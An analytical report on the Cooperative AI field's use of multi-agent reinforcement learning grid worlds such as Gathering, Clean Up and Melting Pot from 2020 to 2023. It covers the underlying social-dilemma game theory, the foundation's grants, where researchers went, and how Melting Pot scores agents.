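# Cooperative AI's investment in multi-agent reinforcement learning testbeds, 2020 to 2023: was it sound research strategy?

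## What was built, and the reasons given in 2020

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and how they can help people cooperate among themselves. The field got its name and research programme in 2020. For about three years afterwards, much of its experimental work used multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several software agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. The environments in this work were small simulated worlds, usually flat grids seen from above, where each agent's private interest conflicted with the group's. A testbed is a standard environment of this kind, or a set of them, in which researchers can train and compare different agents.

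From 2023, attention shifted to language-model agents, which are large language models that take actions over many steps, usually by writing text or calling tools. These models start with a great deal of language and general knowledge, while agents in grid worlds typically start with none and learn from the points they receive. The people who built the grid worlds chose them for reasons that rest on some elementary game theory.

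### The dilemma in one table

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes using prison terms. Two suspects are held in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so two rational suspects both testify and each serve a year more than if both had stayed silent.

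The same structure is easier to work with in points, where more is better. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use these numbers for it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The first number in each cell is the row player's score, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

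Defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. If the game is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

Game theorists label the payoffs with letters: R for mutual cooperation (3 here), P for mutual defection (1), T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (4), and S for the sucker's payoff from cooperating with a defector (0). A table counts as a social dilemma if R is greater than P, R is greater than S, and 2R is greater than T + S, which ensures that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. It must also give players at least one motive to defect, either greed (T greater than R) or fear (P greater than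 S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt, in which a hunter goes after small game for fear that the partner will not turn up to hunt the stag, has only fear. All three are mixed-motive games, since the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

### From one choice to a thousand steps

In a table like this, a player chooses once whether to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues objected that in real dilemmas, cooperating takes time and comes in degrees, each party sees only part of the situation, and each can react to what the other is starting to do. On this view, "cooperative" should describe a policy, a rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does next.

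They replaced the table with a world that has many states, in which the players' joint moves determine both the next state and everyone's rewards. In Gathering, one of their two examples, two players move around a grid and collect apples. Each player sees a window of the map around itself and has eight actions: four steps, two turns, standing still, and firing a beam. An apple is worth one point and grows back after a delay. Two hits from the beam remove a player from the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no points and no action is labelled "defect", but a player that keeps shooting to have the apples to itself is defecting. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

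To decide whether such a world is a social dilemma, the researchers estimate its payoff table. They pick one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, play members of the two sets against each other, and average the long-run rewards until the four cells settle. If the four payoffs satisfy the inequalities above, the world is a sequential social dilemma. For Gathering, the cooperators were agents that had learned where apples were plentiful and a hit put a player out only briefly, and the defectors had learned where apples were scarce and a hit put a player out for much longer. Most of the settings that passed the test were prisoner's dilemmas. Fear is a reason to defect in these settings, because two aggressive players take turns putting each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets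 none.

The authors acknowledge a weakness in the definition. Cooperativeness is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose the cut-off, such as how much use of the beam counts as defection. Whether a world is a sequential social dilemma therefore depends on which policies are chosen to represent cooperation and defection.

Leibo and colleagues also conceded that realism alone would not justify the added complexity. They argued that grid worlds were worth using because they lead to different predictions from payoff tables. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf nearby earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Gathering and Wolfpack both contain prisoner's dilemmas, so a theorist with only the tables would treat them alike. Yet when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering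 and more cooperative in Wolfpack. They suggest that larger networks learn hard skills more readily, and that the hard skill is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

This is a good argument for grid worlds, but it depends on how hard a behaviour is to learn from scratch. It applies less clearly to an agent that can already plan and coordinate. So it was an open question from the start how much transfer there would be, meaning how much later work on language-model agents would draw on the tools, concepts, findings and researchers that the grid worlds produced.

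### How the agents learn, and why they drift towards defection

A reinforcement learner tries actions and comes to prefer those that reward follows. The agents in Gathering kept an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each step they adjusted it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the term with "max" is the agent's estimate for the best action it could take there. The discount γ, 0.99 by default, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now, and α sets the size of the adjustment. A neural network stored the estimates. The agents moved entirely at random at first, but the share of random moves fell to one in ten over training. The researchers measured behaviour after 40 million steps.

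The simplest way to train two agents in the same environment is to have each treat the other as part of that environment. Researchers call such agents independent learners. Each agent's environment then changes as the other learns, but neither agent accounts for how its own behavior contributes to that change.

With the payoffs in the table above, a learner whose partner cooperates with probability q earns 3q on average by cooperating and 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, by defecting. Defecting is one point better for every value of q, so a learner that follows its own reward defects more and more. The same is true of its partner. Both end up with 1 point a round, although neither ever made a move that lowered its own score, given what the other was doing at that moment.

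Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, copying one's last move, steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, while steady defection earns 4 once and 1 from then on. With these payoffs, anyone who values the next round at more than a third of the present one does better to cooperate. The agents in Gathering valued the next step at 0.99 of the present one, so they were clearly patient enough. The difficulty is learning to cooperate in the first place. Two beginners who act at random do not reward or punish each other, so defecting has no later consequences and still earns one point more. Once both defect nearly all the time, a single cooperative move earns 0 instead of 1.

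Researchers have described this trap in stronger and weaker terms. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) says the cooperative equilibria of the endlessly repeated game exist but are "notoriously hard to converge to" for self-interested learners. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) claims that simple learners of this kind will always end in mutual defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) found an exception to the 2020 claim. An isolated pair of selfish learners converges to mutual defection, but a population whose members learn at different speeds settles on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, with payoffs close to the best the group could achieve.

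Experiments with Gathering had already shown that agents mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful and learned to shoot where apples were scarce. The more weight an agent gave to the future, the more readily it defected, probably because the benefit of shooting a rival comes only later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed. The claim that independent learners tend towards defection therefore almost always holds for a pair of them in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in a grid world it depends on conditions such as these.

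*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) began from the observation that human groups often find ways to cooperate in complicated dilemmas that stretch over time, while models from behavioural economics could explain this only in games reduced to a payoff table. The paper introduced Clean Up, now a standard game, in which players earn points by picking berries. The berries stop growing if a river gets too dirty, but cleaning the river earns the cleaner nothing. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, later included Clean Up in Melting Pot, the test suite that became the best-known product of the whole effort.

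By the end of 2020, researchers had a well-defined failure to study, a class of grid worlds in which anyone with the computing power could reproduce it, and a series of proposed remedies. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* lists eight publications since 2017 with strategies that bring reinforcement learners to cooperate. Those are attractive conditions for an experimental science, and they partly explain why the grid worlds drew researchers.

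### The agenda of December 2020

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), dated 15 December 2020, gave the field its programme. It defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Seven of its eight authors gave DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, as an affiliation. They included Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, who had both worked on Gathering and Wolfpack. The paper led to a $15 million foundation, according to a summary page of the same title from GovAI, the research centre where Allan Dafoe then worked.

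Dafoe and colleagues sort the skills that cooperation needs into four groups and attach a small game to most of them.

Understanding is the ability to take account of other agents' beliefs, preferences and likely behaviour. Two researchers who would both enjoy working on the same problem can still end up working on different ones if one does not know what the other wants.

Players may need to communicate even when they know the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, both players may know that hunting together is best and still need a way to tell each other that they will turn up. When their interests conflict, messages are harder to trust because each side has a reason to mislead the other.

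Commitment covers cases where information does not help. In the prisoner's dilemma nobody is misinformed, and talking changes nothing. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best reply is to cooperate. The paper's everyday example is a driver who would let another car into the lane if that car could promise not to stay there.

Institutions are the rules, norms and authorities that change the game itself, from the convention of driving on one side of the road to contracts and courts.

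They gave several reasons for taking this up at that moment. The best-known results in game-playing AI, in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, had come mostly from games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which leaves the players nothing to cooperate about. Yet of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, the vast majority contain some common interest. They believed that pure conflict is rare in the real world too, though the count of possible games is little evidence of how often each kind occurs. They also used keywords to classify the multi-agent papers that different fields cite. Work on pure conflict received about 10 to 15 per cent of these citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. They suspected that researchers had favoured games of pure conflict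 because they are mathematically tractable, and a similar suspicion could later be raised about grid worlds. Finally, they thought the work was timely because cooperation rests on conventions and precedents, and AI systems already in use might lock in bad ones.

The agenda's discussion of experiments is brief. It calls for training environments and tasks that tell a learner how well it is doing, and that involve cooperative skills which are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". A workshop statement published on 1 September, and reprinted in the paper's appendix, has nearly the same sentence but without "measurable", which was added by December.

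The authors say the environments will be important "from that perspective", by which they mean the perspective of people "especially impressed by and immersed in the achievements of deep learning" and of reinforcement learning. They add that researchers who build social tools and platforms will have other views of how best to make progress. When they call the new field a bet, they are betting that productive conversations between disciplines are waiting to happen, and the bet doesn't include a commitment to a particular apparatus.

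The agenda set out conditions that grid worlds happened to meet rather well, though it did not tell anyone to build them. A sequential social dilemma is designed so that cooperation is beneficial, and cooperation is demonstrably non-trivial there because independent learners so often fail to achieve it. Researchers can find out whether agents can learn to cooperate by training them, and can measure cooperation by counting apples or shots. The same people had earlier argued for multi-agent worlds on separate grounds. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) proposed that agents who compete and cooperate keep setting each other new tasks, so a shared world generates its own curriculum. On that hypothesis, grid worlds were a possible route to more intelligent agents as well as a place to study cooperation.

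### What the agenda made of language

Language features throughout the agenda. Communication is one of its four capabilities, and the authors call common ground between humans and machines, the shared background that gives a message its meaning, perhaps the greatest challenge in that area. They connect it directly with building a useful chatbot. They cite the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, for the state of the art and again on writing assistants that will have to learn their users' preferences. They count progress in natural-language processing among the reasons the time was right for this research.

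However, the authors discuss language models as chatbots and assistants that talk with a person. The passages on communication between machines deal mainly with emergent communication, in which agents invent their own signals through training. The authors report that the resulting codes lack typical features of human language, such as the ability to build new meanings from reusable parts, and that much work remains before people and machines could use them together. In discussing social norms, they describe grid-world games as the state of the art in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They do not propose putting a language model into a social dilemma and observing its behavior.

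The testbeds had the same gap. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write in a footnote to the Melting Pot paper that communication and language was the largest category of existing research their suite left out, and that they saw no reason others could not add it later.

The people involved had contact with language modelling. *Cooperative AI* (2020), the programme of the workshop that accompanied the agenda at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, among the organisers. Its call for submissions has ten topics, including agent communication and negotiation, but not language models.

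### Dates, and the question

GPT-3 was public almost seven months before the agenda. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable predecessor, that took on new tasks from a few examples given as text, without further training. The first draft of the agenda dates from August 2019, so the references to GPT-3 must be later additions to a plan already under way. The first well-known simulation with language-model agents came in April 2023, when *Generative Agents* (2023) put 25 of them in a small simulated town. The researchers had to add a good deal to the model: a written record of each agent's experiences, a procedure that condenses these into more general reflections, and another that retrieves the relevant ones when the agent plans its day. Researchers kept using grid worlds after that. *SocialJax*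 (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a set of sequential social dilemmas in faster software because training agents in the older environments took so much computing.

| Date | Grid worlds and cooperative AI | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Gathering and Wolfpack | |
| August 2019 | First draft of the agenda | |
| May 2020 | | GPT-3 |
| December 2020 | Workshop (12th) and agenda (15th) | |
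| July 2021 | Melting Pot | |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Melting Pot contest | Simulated town of 25 agents (April) |
| March 2025 | SocialJax | |

The agenda's questions about trust, promises, deception and norms do not depend on the kind of agent used to study them. The choice of experimental vehicle, meaning the kind of agent and environment a researcher uses to study a question, is separate, and this report is about whether that choice was sound.

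The investment can be judged by two standards, which can give different answers. The first is whether it was reasonable given what a careful researcher knew in December 2020, when GPT-3 had been published but nobody had yet shown a town of language-model agents, and when anyone could reproduce failures of cooperation between pairs of reinforcement learners. By that standard, a choice can be reasonable and still turn out badly. The second is whether people who work on language-model agents have since drawn on the test suite, the design of its evaluations, the training methods, the findings, or the researchers whom the money supported. Those results need to be compared with what other research might have produced, because talented people working for several years would have produced something on almost any project.

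## Where the grants and the researchers went

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that grew out of the 2020 agenda, publishes a list of its grants, which gives a first measure of how much money went into the field. Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder, has committed $15 million to the foundation. Allan Dafoe, the agenda's first author, is a trustee of the foundation, and Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, who worked on Gathering and Clean Up, are advisers.

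Seven of the grants on the Cooperative AI Foundation's list had begun by the end of 2023.

| Type | Project | Host | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testbeds | Melting Pot contest (Dylan Hadfield-Menell) | MIT | 2023–24 | USD 134,175 |
| Multi-agent learning | New lab of Jakob Foerster | Oxford | 2021–23 | GBP 166,370 |
| Multi-agent learning | Opponent shaping (Akbir Khan) | University College London | 2023 | GBP 10,000 |
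| Multi-agent learning | Collective learning (Wolfram Barfuss) | Bonn | 2023–25 | EUR 172,000 |
| Theory | New lab of Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | 2021–25 | USD 500,000 |
| Theory | Intention in cooperation (Joseph Halpern) | Cornell | 2023–25 | USD 123,682 |
| Language models | Cooperation and negotiation (Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine) | Washington and Berkeley | 2023–25 | USD 450,000 |

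Opponent shaping means choosing one's actions with a view to how they will change what the other agent learns.

The totals below are calculated at $1.30 to the pound and $1.10 to the euro. The pound rate is inferred from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), which gives its largest grant so far as GBP 385,000, presumably one of its USD 500,000 grants. The euro rate is an assumption.

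| Type | Grants | Approximate total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testbeds | 1 | $134,000 | 8% |
| Multi-agent learning | 3 | $418,000 | 26% |
| Theory | 2 | $624,000 | 38% |
| Language models | 1 | $450,000 | 28% |
| All | 7 | $1,626,000 | 100% |

Testbeds and multi-agent learning together received about a third of the money. That share stays between 32 and 36 per cent if either exchange rate moves by ten cents.

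The share going to testbeds and multi-agent learning was probably higher for most of the period. The foundation lists its grants in chronological order, and the language-model grant comes after three that started in 2024, although its own dates begin in 2023, so it was probably a late decision. Without that grant, the share is 47 per cent.

Much of the money for multi-agent learning went to work other than grid worlds. The Oxford grant let Foerster's group hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The Bonn grant pays for a study of when learning agents come to cooperate without being designed to. The study uses methods from the physics of complex systems and large public-goods games, in which each player can contribute to something that benefits everyone. Khan's grant paid for tests of opponent shaping against new learners and in more complex games. Related independent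 work produced a version of some Melting Pot scenarios that takes less compute to run. Only the contest grant went directly to a grid-world testbed, and it was 8 per cent of the total and less than 1 per cent of the foundation's $15 million.

This fits the Cooperative AI Foundation's (2024) strategy of starting with a broad portfolio, learning what works, and making bolder bets later. The strategy came after these grants, so it may partly describe what the foundation had already done. Either way, it is hard to argue that grid worlds used up the philanthropic money for cooperative AI.

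The grant list omits DeepMind's spending, which was probably the largest cost. DeepMind built Gathering, Clean Up and Melting Pot, and its researchers helped run the 2023 contest, but it does not appear to have published what it spent on staff and computing for the testbeds. If ten people had worked on them at a full cost of $200,000 a year each (both figures are invented), one year of their time would have cost more than all seven grants combined. Whether the investment was sound therefore depends mostly on how DeepMind's researchers used their time, which the public figures barely cover.

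### How the funding changed after 2023

The Cooperative AI Foundation has published ten more grants that started in 2024 or 2025. They add up to about $2.1 million, with the Swedish krona converted at ten US cents. The list is incomplete, since the foundation noted in July 2025 that it still had to add four more grants made that year.

Three of the ten summaries mention multi-agent reinforcement learning, and these projects received about a third of the money. Only one project, led by Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard, relies on it alone. They received $140,000 for methods that find Stackelberg equilibria, in which one party commits to a strategy first and the others respond. The other two projects combine it with language models. Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at Michigan received $347,424 to develop measures of cooperativeness that work for both reinforcement learning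 agents and language model agents. Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard received $213,707 for a system to support humanitarian negotiators. It uses reinforcement learning to develop strategies for forming coalitions and language models to extract information from case files, and the project will test it with frontline negotiators.

Two other projects are close in subject to the earlier research. Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington received $293,574 to study how norms emerge among self-interested agents. His project includes GovSim, an environment for language models based on games about shared resources, so it can be used to study much the same question as the grid worlds in which agents compete for apples. Eugene Vinitsky at New York University received $150,974 for work on agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar teams. He will test them in Welfare Diplomacy, a game that other researchers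 developed as a benchmark for language models. None of the ten summaries mentions building a new grid world.

The Cooperative AI Foundation had trouble spending its budget in 2024, the first year of its open grant programme. It funded three proposals worth about GBP 660,000, less than half of what it had set aside. It reported that a large majority of proposals were outside its scope, and that it had not yet funded any without conditions or revisions. If good proposals were also scarce from 2021 to 2023, the contest grant is unlikely to have displaced a better project, but this is a guess because the foundation has not published comparable figures for those years. The contest did take up the time of people who could have been working on something else.

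The Cooperative AI Foundation responded by narrowing its scope. For 2025 it prioritized measuring how AI systems behave when cooperation is at stake, in two areas. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* covers what systems can do, and *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* covers what they tend to do, such as whether they are spiteful or care about fairness. Applicants in both areas could use multi-agent reinforcement learning or foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which language-model agents run, but they had to justify why their results should apply to more advanced agents in complex settings.

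In its advice to applicants, the foundation wrote that research is less likely to be relevant if it depends heavily on properties of current systems that later ones may not share. This concern could apply to a study of how one language model responds to a particular prompt as well as to work in grid worlds. Some grid-world results depend less on such properties than others. The incentive to defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma comes from the payoffs, so it applies to any agent that tries to maximise its own score, but the effect of network size in Gathering probably depended on how those agents learned to aim.

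In June 2026 the foundation launched its next, stricter funding call with Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic research funder), Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The partners are offering up to $10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), projects can receive up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier. The fund is about six times the size of the seven early grants combined, and the partners expect to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

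In Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the partners explain that most safety evaluations examine one model at a time, while large groups of interacting agents may suddenly develop new collective behaviour. The full text of the call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, puts testbeds first because researchers cannot easily compare results in the other areas without realistic, reproducible environments. It calls for environments where populations of agents built on the most advanced models interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory and economic constraints.

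It then rules out "toy systems", meaning proposals that do not engage with such agents under realistic conditions. Its examples include repeated games with payoff tables, unless applicants have a credible method for extending their results to agents that use language and tools. Most of the earlier grid-world research would fail this test if proposed today.

In the call, the funders still think a shared environment is the place to start, and they want one that lets researchers compare methods, as Melting Pot was meant to do. They are also interested in substitutes that take less compute, such as small models that imitate larger ones in simulations, provided the imitation is faithful. The partners seem to have concluded that the problem with grid worlds was that their agents differed too much from the agents people now deploy, not that the environments were simplified.

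The call also excludes research that mainly aims to make agents more capable, including better at cooperating in general, without a clear safety motivation. The 2020 agenda had encouraged work on cooperative skills because they could improve joint welfare, so anyone applying to continue that programme would have to change its purpose as well as its agents.

### Who moved and who stayed

The investment also gave researchers experience. The table shows the posts of nine who wrote grid-world papers, or who led or worked on one of the early grants. The posts come from the foundation's own lists of trustees, advisers and affiliates, except for Lanctot's and Schroeder de Witt's.

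| Researcher | Part in the earlier work | Post or activity in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Leibo | Gathering, Clean Up, Melting Pot | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Thore Graepel | Gathering | Google DeepMind and University College London |
| Marc Lanctot | Gathering | Google DeepMind; methods for reasoning about other agents |
| Edward Hughes | Clean Up | Chief scientist, Inherent; mentored a project on language-model agents |
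| Jakob Foerster | Oxford grant | Associate professor, Oxford; students work on multi-agent learning |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | Oxford grant | Supervises doctoral students at Oxford; multi-agent security |
| Akbir Khan | Opponent-shaping grant | Technical staff, Anthropic |
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon grant | Professor, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford; game theory of AI agents |
| Natasha Jaques | Language-model grant | University of Washington and Google DeepMind |

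For Leibo, Graepel and Khan the job titles say nothing about which agents they study. There is more to go on for the others.

Hughes is the clearest case of a researcher taking a question from one kind of agent to another. He mentored Aron Vallinder on a project about cultural evolution among language-model agents, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes. The project looked for conditions under which populations of these agents develop stable norms of cooperation as they play public-goods and other economic games. Clean Up is also about a public good, the clean river. But economists were using public-goods games long before anyone built a grid world, so a researcher with no background in reinforcement learning could have come up with the same project.

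Schroeder de Witt now works on the security of systems in which many AI agents interact. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), he argued that agents' interactions can create or amplify threats. One of his doctoral students, Sumeet Ramesh Motwani, is interested in using reinforcement learning to train language models in cooperative settings. The Oxford grant is therefore a plausible example of multi-agent learning methods reaching language model research through a researcher the grant paid for.

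Foerster's group is still interested in how agents learn together. Two of his doctoral students won fellowships in 2026. Alistair Letcher lists reinforcement learning and multi-agent learning among his subjects. Shashank Reddy Chirra wants to design open-ended environments that lead agents to negotiate and debate, and to study what pretraining adds. Pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, gives language models general knowledge that grid-world agents lack. Chirra's project is therefore hard to classify as either continuing the old approach or leaving it.

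At the foundation's summer school in August 2026, Lanctot argued that research on multi-agent AI should move beyond perfectly rational opponents and account for mixed motives, adaptation and agents' ability to model one another. One of his methods, Policy-Space Response Oracles, builds a population of strategies by repeatedly training a new strategy that does well against a mixture of the existing ones. The argument and the method both come from the research tradition that produced grid worlds, but neither depends on them.

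Some younger researchers still work with multi-agent reinforcement learning. Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town, studies how agents can learn cooperative skills from recorded data without further interaction. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), he won the prize for best poster with "Molten Pot", a set of evaluations and datasets presumably named after Melting Pot. He won it two months after the funding call that would have excluded much work using this older approach.

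### Fellowships and summer schools

The Cooperative AI Foundation held its first summer school in 2023, when it already named both language modelling and multi-agent reinforcement learning as sources of recent progress. More than 65 people attended the school in 2025 and 45 in 2026.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowships began in 2025. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) reports 16 fellows from 177 applications, or 9 per cent, though the foundation's later summary of its impact gives the number of applications as 150. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) names 14 fellows from 240 applications, or 6 per cent.

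| Fellowship | Applications | Fellows | Money for living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 177 | 16 | Up to $40,000 a year, plus tuition fees |
| 2026 | 240 | 14 | Up to $40,000 a year, for the highest-ranked applicants only |
| 2027 | Open until 20 December 2026 | | None |

The 2025 terms come from *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*. For 2027, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* (2026) offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. The fellowship is now less of a salary and more of a supplement for students who already have funding. Applications rose by about a third in 2026 even though most fellows could no longer expect money to live on, which suggests that interest in the field does not depend mainly on the stipend.

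The fellows' self-descriptions give a rough idea of how the subject has changed. Three of the 16 fellows in the first group mention multi-agent reinforcement learning by name, and one of them, Chandler Smith, also works with language models. None of the 14 in the second group does, although Letcher's interests come close. These biographies are short, so a fellow may use a method without mentioning it. The foundation also chose the fellows, so the change may reflect its priorities as much as the applicants'.

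### Why these careers are weak evidence

People who trained or worked on multi-agent learning went on to study language-model agents or to work at leading AI companies, but the investment cannot be credited with all of these careers. Language models became the main subject of AI research in these years, and a great many researchers moved to them from other areas. Some of the people in the table would surely have moved whatever they had been doing in 2021.

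The people in the foundation's lists are also not a random sample of those who worked on grid worlds. They are advisers, speakers, grant holders and fellows, partly because their careers went well. Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques led or co-led the projects that received about 72 per cent of the early grant money (arithmetic), and all three now advise the foundation. This is not evidence of anything improper, because the foundation allows advisers to apply for grants and gives external reviewers an important role in those cases. But a list of successful people connected with the foundation was always likely to include the people it had funded, and it omits anyone who worked on grid worlds and then left research.

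Funders also try to choose people who would do well anyway. Khan received GBP 10,000 in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, but the grant is too small to explain much of that. Working on opponent shaping may have helped him, and so may the ability that led the foundation to fund him.

The foundation's survey results have a similar limitation. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) says that 74 per cent of attendees of the 2024 summer school reported being more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. People who apply to a summer school on a subject are already interested in it, and the figure doesn't measure what they did afterwards. Tilli acknowledges that such programmes typically take years to have a measurable effect and that it is too early to judge the long-term impact of many of the grants.

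A better test would compare people who were similar at the start. The foundation turned down 161 fellowship applicants in 2025 and 226 in 2026, so it could follow those who narrowly missed out and compare their later work with that of the fellows. But this would measure the effect of the fellowship, which started after the main period of investment in grid worlds. Measuring what the grid worlds themselves contributed would require taking researchers with similar records who began in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in other kinds of reinforcement learning and in language modelling, and comparing what each group achieved with language-model agents. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

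Even that would miss part of what people learn. Someone who has watched reinforcement learners exploit a badly designed reward may design a better experiment with language models, but the resulting paper would not show where the skill came from. Test suites, training methods and findings are easier to trace through their use in later research.

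## Melting Pot and its 2023 contest

Melting Pot is the easiest product of the grid-world research to trace, because DeepMind released it as free software and researchers who use it name it in their papers. DeepMind (2021) claimed in its announcement that nobody yet had a systematic way to test whether agents trained by MARL could deal with unfamiliar partners. That question applies to any kind of agent, so Melting Pot is a good place to look for transfer.

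### How a test works

Agents that train together can adapt so closely to each other's habits that a high score is little evidence of how they would do with anyone else. Machine-learning researchers usually guard against this by testing a system on material it did not see in training. In reinforcement learning that means building new environments, and Leibo and colleagues compared the work of building one to making a new computer game. Their solution was to put new players in an existing game, which creates a new test because the other players are part of what an agent has to deal with.

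Melting Pot calls the game itself, with its map, objects and rules, the substrate. The agents under test are the focal population. The other players are bots that Melting Pot's designers prepared beforehand, called the background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population. Focal agents can train in the substrate for as long as their developers like, but they first meet the bots in the test, after training.

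Melting Pot's version of Clean Up has seven players and replaces the berries with apples worth one point each. A player can clean only the stretch of river just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to help. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits for 50 steps. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the expanded edition of the suite, describes a series of scenarios for this game, including these five.

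| Focal players | Bots | What the bots do | What works best for the focal players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Clean a great deal and rarely eat | Eat, and leave the cleaning to the bots |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Clean all at once, then hurry back to eat |
| 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, eat for 200, and so on | Clean while the bots eat |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans if at least two others are cleaning | Have two players clean some of the time |
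| 5 | 2 | Clean if at least three others are cleaning | Have three players clean to get the bots started |

A scenario is in resident mode if focal players outnumber the bots, and it tests whether the group's way of cooperating survives the presence of a few strangers. If the bots are in the majority, the scenario is in visitor mode, and it tests whether the focal players can work out the bots' conventions and fit in. Leibo and colleagues explain why both matter with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars, which have to drive well whether they turn out to be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The company does not know in advance which it will be.

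The designers build each bot by rewarding a network for pursuing simple goals, such as cleaning the river, and then writing short Python rules that switch it from one goal to another. One bot made this way cleans only when others do. The designers watch each candidate play 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that does not behave as intended.

The best response is not always what most people would call cooperative. Against the four altruists in the first row, a focal population loses points if its members help clean the river. Agapiou and colleagues defend this by arguing that the bots already clean enough, so everyone is better off if the focal players eat instead. That is true in the game, but it means that agents score highly in this scenario by noticing that they can live off others' work.

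### From apples to a score

The main measure is the per-capita focal return, the average reward of the focal players in a scenario:

R̄ = (1/m) · Σ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all the players. E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected total reward over an episode, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, and m is the number of focal players. The evaluator fills each focal place by drawing at random from the population under test, so the population's designers cannot decide in advance that one agent will clean and another will eat. Agents can still divide the work, but they have to arrange it among themselves once the game starts.

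Points in one game are not comparable with points in another, so the researchers put them on a common scale:

score = (R̄ − worst) / (best − worst)

In the 2023 contest, "worst" and "best" were the lowest and highest results of a set of reference agents from *Melting Pot 2.0*. An entry that scored above 1 did better than the best of these agents.

In an invented example with three focal players and four bots in Clean Up, the worst reference agents averaged 10 apples and the best averaged 70.

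| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Apples of the three focal players | 120, 90, 60 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Per-capita focal return | 90 | 60 |
| Score | (90 − 10) / 60 = 1.33 | (60 − 10) / 60 = 0.83 |
| Apples of each bot | 10 | 50 |
| Apples of all seven players | 310 | 380 |

Entry A wins easily because the formula does not include the bots' apples, even though the seven players together are better off with entry B.

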